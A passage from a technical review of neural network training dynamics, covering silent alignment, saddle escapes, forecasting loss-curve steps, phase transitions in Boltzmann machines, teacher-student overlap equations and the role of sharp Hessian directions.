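The formula works even for ordinary random weights, which are not aligned with the modes of the data. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) offer an explanation in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They found that small networks become aligned early in training, while the loss is still flat, and they call this silent alignment.

In a linear network with one output and a target of strength s, only the parts of the two layers that lie along the target's direction change while the weights are small. The sum of these two parts grows like e^(st/τ), their difference decays like e^(−st/τ), and the other weights stay roughly where they started. After a time of 3τ/s, the growing part has increased by a factor of 20 relative to the rest. The directions of the weights therefore settle within a time of order τ/s, however small the initial weights are. The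 loss begins to fall only after a time of order (τ/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the initial weights, so smaller initial weights delay this drop.

So the directions of the weights are the fast variables, and the strength along them is the slow one. This isn't quite Haken's slaving, in which the fast variables decay much faster than the slow ones grow. Here the difference between the layers decays exactly as fast as their sum grows, and the misaligned weights don't decay at all but only become negligible by comparison. The fast and slow variables separate because the weights start small, so the growing part has to grow a lot.

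Atanasov and colleagues looked for alignment in nonlinear networks by measuring the tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. They trained a network of ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones) to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 whitened MNIST images. The kernel's pattern matched the labels by about time 50, while its overall size and the loss began to change at about time 300. They saw the same order of events with CIFAR-10 photographs, including in a small residual network trained with a more realistic optimiser.

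Whitening matters for this result because, with ordinary correlated inputs, the kernel's directions keep changing while the loss falls, so the two phases overlap. The argument is also weaker for networks with more than two layers. There, the alignment time and the waiting time depend on the initial size of the weights in the same way, so making the weights smaller no longer separates them. The experiments still showed a gap, but the theory does not guarantee one.

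### Forecasting the step from two readings

While a is far below s, the factor (s − a) in its equation is nearly constant, so

ln a ≈ ln a₀ + 2st/τ

The logarithm of the strength rises in a straight line, so two readings are enough to estimate both s and the time of the step. For the mode with s = 1 in the table, the exact strengths are 0.00271 at 0.5τ and 0.00734 at 1τ. The slope between them gives s ≈ 0.995 and predicts that the mode will be half learned at 3.46τ, against a true value of 3.45τ. At 1τ the stronger mode is only 12% learned, so the weaker mode's step can be predicted before most of the stronger mode's step has happened. If the first reading were 5% too low and the second 5% too high, the predicted time would be 0.19τ too early.

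The loss curve would not have shown this, because by 1τ the weaker mode's growth has lowered the total loss by about 0.1%, while the stronger mode has lowered it by a fifth. Before training a linear network, the forecaster can compute from the data which pair of patterns to measure.

As at any saddle, there is no critical slowing down. Once the network has learned the stronger mode, a disturbance to that mode decays at the rate 6/τ before, during and after the second step. Monitoring for a fall in recovery rates would therefore miss the step, even though the mode strength predicts it to within 1%. Linear networks are also convenient for testing other proposed warnings, such as correlations between losses, because the true step times are known.

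The forecast can fail even here. If the network has only one hidden unit, it has room for only one mode, and the equations of Saxe and colleagues have a single stable solution, which contains the mode with s = 3. The weaker mode at first grows at almost its usual rate, so two early readings would predict a step for it. Its strength rises nearly eightfold, to about 0.008 at 1.22τ, and then decays because the stronger mode occupies the hidden unit. Early growth shows that a direction is unstable at the current saddle, but the step occurs only if that direction stays unstable as the other modes grow.

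### How far the picture extends to nonlinear networks

The straight line comes from multiplying exactly two small weights. With r small layers in a row, the gradient for each contains the product of the other r − 1, so a typical weight w grows as dw/dt ∝ w^(r−1). Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that this rule also determines the time of the first escape in deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. If the first r layers start at size ε and the others at ordinary size, the escape time does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like ε^(−(r−2)) for r of 3 or more. Adding more layers of ordinary size changes only the constant factor.

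For three small layers, extrapolating the logarithm can give a forecast that is far too late. Let w start at 0.01 and follow dw/dt = w². After 20 units of time, w is 0.0125, and a straight line through the logarithms predicts that it will reach 0.5 at about time 350, but it does so at time 98. The forecast should instead extrapolate 1/w, which falls linearly from 100 to 80 over the first 20 units. The Hessian does not help here, because the curvature at the starting saddle can be zero in every direction. A forecaster therefore has to know the growth law as well as the direction.

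The wait is also inversely proportional to the size of the average product of input and target, which one can compute directly from a training set. Rawal and DeWeese fitted the formula's one unknown constant to a single MNIST condition, and the formula then closely predicted escape times for other starting sizes and targets on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Features can cancel in this average. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two equally strong features so that they came closer to cancelling, the wait grew as predicted, although neither feature had become weaker.

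Their proof covers only the first escape from the saddle, in networks with a single output. In these networks, several features leave the saddle together, in fixed proportions, because the correlation between the inputs and a single output has only one singular value. A single step in a loss curve can therefore reflect several new features. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that one singular value dominates the deeper layers of the best escape direction. In layer ℓ, it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This guarantees a factor of only 2 in the sixteenth layer, and the result also covers only the first escape.

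*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives the most general account of the later steps. It covers networks built from units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words). The paper proves that any point where a narrow network stops learning corresponds to a stopping point for a wider network, for instance with the extra units at zero. It also proves that units that begin with equal weights keep them equal, so a wide network can go on behaving like a narrow one. Together, these results give a route from each saddle to the next along which the network gains one effective unit.

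Gradient descent follows such a route only if one direction or unit grows much faster than the rest. In a linear network, the direction with the largest singular value grows fastest. In networks quadratic in each unit's inner weights, which include simplified attention, the unit that happens to start largest grows fastest. Its growth resembles dv/dt = v², which increases the ratio between larger and smaller units over time. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.005, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has only doubled. Under exponential growth, the first would still be just twice as large as the second.

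The distinction leads to different predictions for linear networks and simplified attention, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus because the largest starting values lie closer together, while widening a linear network hardly changes its plateaus. Making all the singular values equal removes every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in simplified attention.

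They analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks, partly by heuristic argument, but deeper networks showed similar steps in simulation. The theory generally does not cover tanh networks, because their weights align at first but then have no path to a one-unit saddle. It also does not cover networks with large random starting weights, because they never come close to the saddles. Large language models do not start with near-zero weights in every layer, so a plateau in one of their loss curves is not by itself evidence of a saddle.

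### Boltzmann machines cross a real threshold

In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the growth of a mode does make an old state unstable. The machine is a generative model, meaning that it learns a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new ones. Its visible units hold the data, for instance one pixel each, and weights connect them to a layer of hidden units. The weights give each configuration of units an energy, and configurations with lower energy are more probable. To draw a sample, a program updates the two layers in turn, choosing each layer's values at random according to their probabilities given the other layer, until the starting configuration no longer matters. Sampling changes the units quickly while the weights stay fixed, and training changes the weights much more slowly.

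Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, worked out the simplest case, a machine with one hidden unit whose data cluster around a pattern and its negative. Each training step strengthens the correlations present in the data and weakens those present in the machine's own samples. At first the samples have no correlations, so the weight w along the pattern grows exponentially, as in a linear network. The average state h of the hidden unit, in a very large machine, satisfies

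h = w tanh(wh)

While w² is below 1, the only solution is h = 0, and the samples form a single cloud. Above 1, that state is unstable and two others branch off at h ≈ ±√(3(w² − 1)), so the cloud splits into two clusters that move apart continuously. This is a pitchfork bifurcation in the fast system, and the slowly growing weight plays the same role as the laser's pump. The state h is an order parameter in the full sense, like u in the two-variable example.

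The usual warning signs should therefore appear. The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the units respond to a small push, grows as 1/(1 − w²) below the threshold, reaching 10 times its initial value at w² = 0.9 and 100 times at w² = 0.99. It is proportional to the variance of the samples along the pattern, so an observer can estimate it from the samples alone. With more patterns in the data, the process repeats. For example, if four clusters form two pairs, the machine first separates the pairs and later splits each of them.

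Bachtis and colleagues then trained machines with many hidden units on human genome data, MNIST digits and CelebA faces. The singular values of the weight matrix rose steeply one after another. If the units have no individual biases, the theory predicts a first split when the largest singular value reaches 4. Biases should raise this threshold somewhat, and the values that fit were 4.45 for MNIST and 5.25 for the genome data, while the CelebA result agreed with 4. In the genome data, the first directions to emerge temporarily matched the principal components, which separate people by continental origin.

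A steep rise in susceptibility could still come from a smooth crossover. Finite-size scaling tests for this by comparing systems of different sizes. Let N be the geometric mean of the numbers of visible and hidden units. For a continuous transition of the predicted type, the peak in susceptibility should grow as √N and narrow as 1/√N, so quadrupling N should double its height and halve its width. Bachtis and colleagues changed the resolution of each dataset, trained machines of different sizes, and rescaled the susceptibility curves accordingly. The curves overlapped near the threshold on all three datasets, most closely for the largest machines. This is much stronger evidence for a transition than a sudden rise in one learning curve. It applies only to the first split, because the later ones, though they looked similar and happened near the same singular value, had no scaling test of their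 own.

The sampling also shows critical slowing down. Near the threshold, the number of updates needed to draw a fresh sample rose as the theory predicts. Training uses these samples to estimate the gradient, so the estimate gets worse just when the machine is learning something new. The splits happened even when the sampling had not settled.

Bachtis and colleagues did not test how well a rise in variance warns of a split. Such a test would need machines that approach the threshold without crossing it. The one-unit case shows that these are possible. If the data are almost clustered, the weight that reproduces them exactly can satisfy w² = 0.9. Training then stops at that weight, after the variance has risen tenfold, and no split follows.

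### A threshold for sparse autoencoders

Most networks do not come with a probability distribution that one can study in this way. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attached one from outside. The method fits a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters to a network's internal activations, without influencing the network. All the clusters start at the average activation and share one precision β, the inverse of their variance. The curvature of the fit along the direction in which the clusters would separate is proportional to β(1 − βλ), where λ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. It reaches zero at

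β_c = 1/λ

The clusters can separate once each is narrower than the spread of the data. The threshold for fixed data has been known since 1990. Yang lets both β and β_c change during training and uses their ratio to measure how far the network has developed.

The clearest case was a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a language model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Yang trained one with 2,048 features on the small language model Pythia-160M for 20,000 steps. A measure of clustering peaked at step 261, which Yang takes as the onset. Before about step 200, how consistently a feature responded to one part of speech did not predict its consistency at the end of training. The rank correlation between current and final consistency was 0.16 at the onset and 0.41 by step 1,000.

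The top tenth of features at step 1,000 finished with an average purity of 0.82. Yang stresses that this is 12 times a random baseline of 0.067, but the median feature's final purity of 0.56 is a more informative comparison. Features also come to resemble their final versions in any training that converges, so the correlation could rise without a bifurcation.

The long delay after the threshold appeared in a different experiment, on grokking, where a network fits its training data early but performs well on unseen data only much later. Small networks learning modular addition crossed the threshold at about step 37, and their test accuracy jumped at about step 8,900. Yang interprets this delay as a slow escape from a state that is already unstable. But the crossing failed as a warning in the only control runs. All 15 runs crossed within the first 60 steps, including the three controls, which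 had no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and had not jumped after 50,000 steps. These three runs ended with the highest ratio of β to β_c.

The timing of the crossing also did not predict the timing of the jump. As Yang reduced weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1, the jump moved from step 8,900 to about step 147,000, while the crossing hardly moved. A power law in the weight decay fits the jump times well, but a forecast based on it uses a known setting of the run, not the ratio. Yang presents the law as an empirical fit, not a consequence of the theory.

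Yang's separate early-warning tests used DINO, a method that trains image networks without labels, on CIFAR pictures. Yang compared four altered runs with one unaltered reference run. Two of the altered runs collapsed from the start. In the other two, the ratio diverged from the reference at epoch 2 (an epoch is one pass through the data), about eight epochs before the accuracy did. But one of these two reached 70% accuracy, against 55% for the reference, so the early change in the ratio indicated a difference but not whether it was harmful. In a second test, which altered training midway, the ratio changed within 1 to 25 batches. Yang ran each condition only once, chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and did not estimate a false alarm rate. The tests also examined changes Yang made to the training, not the arrival of a new ability.

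## Teacher and student networks: where a few variables provably suffice

The most complete theory of how a nonlinear network learns concerns an artificial task in which a student network learns to match the labels that a teacher network with fixed weights assigns to random inputs. The experimenter knows the teacher's weights, so they can measure how close the student is to each part of the solution, which is not possible with photographs or text. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) reduced the student's training to a few equations that become exact as the input dimension grows.

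### The overlaps

Suppose the student has N inputs and K hidden units. Hidden unit i has a weight vector Jᵢ, receives the signal xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ from an input ξ, and applies an S-shaped function g to that signal. The student's output is the sum of g(xᵢ) over its hidden units. The teacher works the same way, with weight vectors Bₙ and signals yₙ = Bₙ·ξ. The components of ξ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and training uses each example only once.

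Saad and Solla describe the student by two sets of dot products, called overlaps:

Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ

Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ

Rᵢₙ measures how far student unit i points in the direction of teacher unit n. Qᵢₖ is the dot product of the weight vectors of student units i and k, so Qᵢᵢ is the squared length of unit i's weight vector. With three hidden units in each network, there are nine values of R and six distinct values of Q, so 15 numbers replace the student's 3N weights.

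These numbers determine the generalisation error, the average error on new inputs. Every signal is a sum of N independent contributions, so for large N the signals follow a joint Gaussian distribution. With mean zero, such a distribution depends only on its variances and covariances, and these are the overlaps: the average of xᵢyₙ is Rᵢₙ, and the average of xᵢxₖ is Qᵢₖ. (The teacher's overlaps with itself are constants of the task.) If each network has one hidden unit with weights of length 1, then for Saad and Solla's choice of g, half the average squared error is

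1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(R/2)

which falls from 1/3 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1.

### Why the overlaps predict their own future

After each example, gradient descent adds (η/N)δᵢξ to the weights of student unit i, where δᵢ is the teacher's output minus the student's, times the slope of g at xᵢ. Taking the dot product with Bₙ shows that Rᵢₙ changes by (η/N)δᵢyₙ. This change depends on the example only through the signals, and the overlaps determine how the signals are distributed. The average change in the overlaps therefore depends only on the overlaps.

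Single examples still push the overlaps up or down at random. Over N examples, the average changes add up to something of order 1, while the random deviations largely cancel and add up to order 1/√N, or about 0.001 for a million inputs. In the limit of large N only the averages remain. If t is the number of examples divided by N,

dRᵢₙ/dt = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dt = η⟨δᵢxₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

where the angle brackets denote averages over inputs. The η² term survives because the squared length of an input is about N, which cancels one of its two factors of 1/N. A companion paper, Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, gives explicit formulas for all these averages, so a computer can follow the overlaps without simulating a network.

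### The symmetric plateau and specialisation

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three hidden units in each network, a learning rate of 0.1, and teacher vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The error first drops quickly to a plateau at about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a student whose weights are all zero. On the plateau, every student unit has about the same overlap, 0.26, with every teacher unit, so all three student units follow the sum of the teacher's units.

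This symmetric state is a fixed point of the equations. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, describes it as strongly attractive in almost all directions and weakly repulsive in one or a few. In a repulsive direction, each student unit moves towards one teacher unit and away from the others. Let d be the gap between its overlap with the chosen teacher unit and its overlap with each of the others. While d is small, it grows by a factor of e in a time

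τ = π(2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2) / (2Kη)

For K = 3 and η = 0.1, τ is 217 examples per input, so the gap d grows tenfold every 500 examples per input. An initial gap d₀ of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 1,000 examples per input, while a gap of 10⁻¹², the scale of Saad and Solla's starting overlaps, takes about 5,500. The plateau therefore lengthens with the logarithm of 1/d₀. Halving the learning rate doubles the plateau's length.

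Random starting weights give overlaps of order 1/√N, so using a hundred times as many inputs should shrink the gap tenfold and lengthen the plateau somewhat. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) shows slightly longer plateaus at 10 million inputs than at 100,000 for two hidden units.

To first order, the growing gap leaves the error unchanged. When d reaches 0.1, a tenth of its final value, the error has fallen by only about 2%. The student units then specialise. Each aligns with one teacher unit, its other overlaps decay to zero, and the error falls towards zero. The gap is an order parameter because it is zero in the symmetric state and non-zero in the specialised ones.

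The gap controls when specialisation happens. Doubling it early in the plateau makes the drop come 150 examples per input earlier. If two student units start with identical weights, they never separate. The initial differences also determine which student unit imitates which teacher unit, but all six pairings give the same function, so the pairing doesn't affect what the student ends up learning.

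As in linear networks, the symmetric state is unstable from the start, and no bifurcation occurs during training. Specialisation can, however, be a true phase transition as the number of training examples increases. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* studies students in equilibrium after noisy training on a given number of examples. With two hidden units, specialisation grows continuously from zero above a critical number of examples, while with three or more it appears in a jump. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) instead finds a continuous transition, beyond which the learning curves for 10 and for a million hidden units coincide. The type of transition therefore seems to depend on details of the model. Comparing students trained on progressively more data might reveal critical slowing down before a continuous transition.

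### A theorem for summary statistics

In *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) proved a general theorem for this kind of reduction when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses fresh examples. A summary statistic is any function of the weights chosen for tracking, such as an overlap, a length or the loss. A set of summary statistics is asymptotically closable if, as the dimension grows, their average change per step and the size of their fluctuations depend only on their current values. Under some smoothness conditions, their path then converges to the solution of a differential equation, which may contain noise.

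The learning rate has a critical scaling with dimension. Below this scaling, the statistics follow the gradient of the average loss. At the critical scaling, the noise adds a systematic drift, like the η² term in the equation for Q, and this drift can create new fixed points.

In one example the student searches for a hidden direction in noisy matrices. Let m be its overlap with that direction and λ the strength of the signal. Once the rest of the student's weights have settled to their usual length, the equation at the critical learning rate is

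dm/dt = 4[(λ − 1)m − m³]

This is the laser equation with signal strength in place of pump strength, so critical slowing down occurs as λ approaches 1 from below. But because λ is fixed by the task and doesn't change during training, the slowing can be seen only by comparing tasks with different values of λ.

A closed set of variables can still be large, and the network it describes can still learn poorly. Ben Arous and colleagues needed 22 statistics for a version of the XOR problem in which the two clusters in each opposite pair share a label. From random starting weights, a small network first converges to a poor classifier with probability 29/32. Adding hidden units moves this probability towards zero.

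### The information exponent and the length of the wait

A randomly initialised student in a high-dimensional space has almost no overlap with its teacher, and the task determines how much this small overlap helps the student learn. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analysed this for a single unknown direction. In N dimensions, the overlap m starts at around 1/√N, or 0.03 for N = 1,000. If the average loss near m = 0 falls in proportion to mᵏ, then m grows at a rate proportional to mᵏ⁻¹, where k is the task's information exponent.

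| Information exponent | Growth rate of m while it is small | Examples needed, up to logarithmic factors | Order of magnitude for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | N | thousand |
| 2 | proportional to m | N log N | several thousand |
| 3 | proportional to m² | N² | million |
| 4 | proportional to m³ | N³ | billion |

Without noise, a task with exponent 3 would take only about N^(3/2) examples. The noise forces the student to use a smaller learning rate, which raises the number to N².

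A small change in the teacher can change the exponent. If the teacher applies x³ to its signal, the exponent is 1, because x³ is correlated with x and the student can start by fitting that linear trend. If it applies x³ − 3x, the correlations with x and x² are both zero for Gaussian inputs, and the exponent is 3. Common functions such as the sigmoid and ReLU have an exponent of 1, so a student learning a single unit of this kind avoids the long wait.

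For exponents of 2 and above, the search for a visible overlap uses almost all the examples. The descent that follows takes a number of examples proportional to N, whatever the exponent. Because of noise, even knowing m exactly early in the search would give only a rough forecast of how long it will take. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues, runs from random starts left the plateau at visibly different times, while runs that started at m = 0.5 all followed nearly the same curve.

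### Is this slaving?

The details of the weights that the overlaps leave out average out because the number of inputs is large. They do not settle to values that the overlaps determine, as Haken's fast variables would. Suppose an experimenter takes the parts of the student's weight vectors that are perpendicular to every teacher vector and rotates them all together. The overlaps, their later course and the error stay the same, but the weights do not return to their old values, as Haken's fast variables would after a push. The reduction to overlaps needs no gap between timescales and holds even far from any instability.

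High dimension first reduces thousands of weights to 15 overlaps. Near the symmetric state, slaving can then reduce the description further, because some overlaps change much faster than others. If all three student units overlap slightly too much with the same teacher unit, Saad and Solla's equations imply that this excess decays about 34 times as fast as the gap d grows. On the plateau, such overlaps settle quickly while d changes slowly.

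An experimenter can also create a gap between timescales. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2023) analysed plateaus and step-by-step learning in wide networks whose second layer trains faster than the first.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, found that a gap between timescales arises on its own when networks train repeatedly on a fixed set of noisy examples. The slow variable γ is the average size of the output weights divided by the square root of the number of hidden units, and it limits how complicated a function the network can compute. If the output weights start small, the network soon learns the useful direction, and training and test error fall together. Much later, after a time proportional to the number of hidden units, γ becomes large enough for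 the network to fit the noise in the labels. Test error then rises and the hidden units lose their alignment with the useful direction, a loss that Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

To test the separation directly, they held γ at a series of fixed values, let everything else settle, and computed the training error at each value. When γ was free to grow, the wider networks had nearly the same errors at the same values of γ. This is good evidence that the other variables are slaved to γ, although it remains open whether the two curves coincide exactly in the limit of infinite width. γ also affects what the network learns, since a network that starts with γ above a threshold fits the noise quickly and skips some or all of the useful learning.

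The equations are exact only for a version of the problem in which Gaussian random functions replace the errors on individual examples, but simulations of ordinary two-layer networks agreed well with them. A developer can compute γ from the weights without knowing the teacher, so it might serve as a warning that an existing ability is about to deteriorate, though not that a new one is about to appear.

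### What breaks closure

**Many hidden units.** The number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of hidden units. A student and teacher with 200 hidden units each and 50 inputs together have 60,100 overlaps, while the student has only 10,000 weights. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies networks of this size and follows the distribution of the overlaps instead of each one. Early in training the distribution is Gaussian, and averages of the overlaps and of their squares are enough to predict the loss. In this phase the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function.

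The description fails when individual student units start to align with individual teacher units, so the variables no longer form a closed system at the transition a forecaster would want to predict. Zhou and colleagues could still estimate when the transition happens from the largest chance overlap, which starts out ahead of the others. If the next part of the function to be learned is cubic and the number of inputs grows in proportion to the width, the wait grows roughly as the width to the power 2.5 at a fixed learning rate. Doubling both then makes the wait between five and six times as long. Measured times followed the predicted scaling in networks with up to 560 hidden units and 560 inputs.

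**Structured inputs.** If the components of the input are correlated, with covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the signals of a student unit and a teacher unit is JᵢᵀΣBₙ. The equation for this quantity contains JᵢᵀΣ²Bₙ, whose equation contains Σ³, and so on. The chain stops early only for special inputs, such as those in the simulations of *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, where Σ has just two distinct eigenvalues, 0.3 and 1.7. There, Σ² equals 2Σ minus 0.51 times the identity matrix, so two sets of overlaps are enough. For photographs and text, Σ has many distinct eigenvalues, and the signals need not be Gaussian.

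**Reused data.** When the student trains on an example for the second time, its weights still contain the term (η/N)δᵢξ from the first. Because ξ·ξ is about N, this term shifts the signal on that example by about ηδᵢ. The shift does not shrink as N grows, and the overlaps do not capture it. *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* (Coolen and Saad, 2000) studies training sets whose size is proportional to the number of inputs. The signals are then no longer Gaussian, and training depends on the particular examples in the set. Montanari and Urbani's equations for this case compare the weights at every pair of times, so the current values of a few variables are no longer enough. Reuse may matter less for large language models, which, as Zhou and colleagues note, train on most of their text only once or twice.

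R cannot be computed without the teacher's weights. The student's own overlaps Q can be, but they respond late. At very small learning rates, the difference between a unit's squared length and its overlap with another unit is d², so a gap d of 0.01 changes it by only 0.0001. At ordinary learning rates, each unit also keeps its own random component, which can hide such a small change.

*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) finds that when students have more hidden units than their teacher, the plateau's length is proportional to the number of student units, while its height does not depend on that number. The error on the plateau is therefore not enough to predict how long the plateau will last. For tasks without a known structure, Ben Arous and colleagues suggest starting from a quantity of interest, such as the loss or the projection onto the leading eigenvectors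 of the Hessian, and adding others until the set closes. Their theorem does not guarantee that such a set will be small.

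## Training at the edge of stability: which directions govern?

Networks trained on photographs or text have no teacher whose weights an experimenter could use as a reference, but their Hessian usually has a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Experiments have shown that the corresponding sharp directions are the fast variables, and that most of the learning happens in other directions. Earlier measurements had suggested that training moves mainly along the sharp directions, in which case ten or so numbers might have stood in for millions of weights.

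### Most of the gradient lies in a few sharp directions

On a task with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k large eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the directions perpendicular to it make up the bulk subspace. A network that sorts images into ten classes therefore has a dominant subspace of about ten dimensions, however many weights it has.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured what fraction of the gradient's squared length lies in the dominant subspace. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits, and both a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs. In each case the fraction started low and rose close to 1 early in training. After about 100 steps the dominant subspace changed little, whereas the subspace of the next ten eigenvectors kept rotating.

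A small step against the gradient g, at learning rate η, lowers the loss by about η|g|². If nearly all of |g|² comes from the gradient's component in the dominant subspace, a step along that component alone should lower the loss nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

### Training continues without them

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by splitting each update into its dominant and bulk parts. They used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 1,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative. Each network first trained with ordinary SGD until the dominant part of the gradient averaged more than 95% of the full gradient's length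 over recent steps. From then on, one copy used only the dominant part of each update (Dom-SGD) and another only the bulk part (Bulk-SGD). They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

A part with 95% of the length has about 90% of the squared length, so by the argument above, Dom-SGD should have reduced the training loss at about 90% of ordinary SGD's speed and Bulk-SGD at only 10%. Instead, Dom-SGD stopped reducing the loss, which slowly rose in the long run, while Bulk-SGD reduced it as effectively as ordinary SGD. Training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty to learn.

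Using the dominant part alone also failed when Song and colleagues trained with momentum or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska found the same pattern in distributed training (*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, 2026). Four copies of a network each took five steps on their own data before averaging their weights. Training stalled when they kept only the dominant part of the averaged step, but removing that part made little difference.

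### Why a large gradient can achieve nothing

Minibatch noise causes the gradient to align with the dominant directions. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from minibatches to the full dataset at step 20,000, the share of the gradient in those directions fell almost to zero at once. Switching back to minibatches restored it just as quickly. Yet runs with and without minibatches followed nearly the same path through weight space.

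They reproduced the effect with only two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At their learning rate of 0.0001, each full-batch step shrinks x by 10% and y by 0.01%. To imitate minibatches, they added 100xy to the loss or subtracted it, at random, at every step. The update for x then becomes

x ← 0.9x ± 0.01y

Within a few dozen steps, the starting value of x has died away and x fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.023y. These fluctuations are tiny, but the valley is so steep along x that the slope in that direction is typically 23 times the slope along y. So x accounts for almost the whole gradient but contributes no lasting progress, because each random push undoes the previous correction. Updating only y still halves y about every 6,900 steps, whereas updating only x leaves y unchanged and the loss stops falling.

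A condition on the learning rate makes the failed argument precise. Consider a direction of curvature h, a displacement w from the minimum, and gradient noise of variance σ². The expected change in the loss in one step is

−ηh²w² + ½η²h(h²w² + σ²)

The argument of Gur-Ari and colleagues includes only the first term. The second is the cost of taking a finite, noisy step, and the loss falls only if

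η < 2hw² / (h²w² + σ²)

Far from the minimum, noise matters little and the limit is close to 2/h. The limit falls as w shrinks. Once w² reaches its settled variance, ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), the limit equals η and the expected gain is zero.

In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) derived such learning-rate limits for groups of directions in a quadratic loss. If the dominant curvatures are far enough above the bulk curvatures, some learning rates exceed the limit for the dominant group but not for the bulk. At those rates, updates along the dominant directions raise the expected loss and updates along the bulk directions lower it, even though the dominant part of the gradient is much larger.

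They also calculated that, with equal noise in every direction and a small learning rate, the dominant subspace's share of the gradient's squared length settles at the sum of the dominant curvatures divided by the sum of all curvatures. For the 50 sharp and 450 flat directions in their simulations, the formula gives a share of 36% when the sharp directions are 5 times as curved as the flat ones and 96% when they are 200 times as curved, assuming equal curvature within each group. The proofs assume that the sharp directions remain a fixed fraction of the total as the dimension grows. An image classifier may have ten sharp directions among millions, so the theory explains the mechanism better than it predicts the numbers for a real network.

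### What the sharp directions still control

The sharp directions affect training mainly by limiting how fast it can go. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2 million weights for 4,000 steps, then multiplied the dominant and bulk parts of its updates by separate factors. Varying the dominant factor between 0.1 and 3 hardly changed the training speed, but large values caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part alone made training much faster, while tripling both made it diverge.

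A training method based on this finding halves the dominant part and quadruples the bulk part. With it, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 needed 50 epochs to reach the test accuracy that a tuned baseline reached in 200. A version that estimates the sharp directions with less compute roughly doubled the training speed of language models with 72 and 134 million weights. This is good evidence of control, since changing the movement along a chosen group of directions changed the speed of learning as expected.

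Removing the dominant part altogether is riskier. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with Bulk-SGD, which removes the part of each update that lies along the sharpest directions, from the first step. At a learning rate of 0.01, removing the 20 sharpest directions gave a test accuracy of about 38%, compared with 40% for ordinary SGD. At 0.1, ordinary SGD reached 41%, while Bulk-SGD reached between 20% and 33%, depending on how many images were used to estimate the Hessian. On MNIST, the sharpness levelled off under ordinary SGD but kept growing under Bulk-SGD, so movement along the sharp directions apparently limits the sharpness.

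The dominant part also helps at the very start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to Dom-SGD at step 30, training kept progressing until about step 50. This fits the condition on the learning rate, because early displacements along the sharp directions are still large compared with the noise.

### The edge of stability

Full-batch training has no minibatch noise, but most of the gradient can still lie along the sharp directions. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run of a vision transformer learning a subset of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rises, for reasons theory has not yet explained, and reaches 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then swing more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss goes up.

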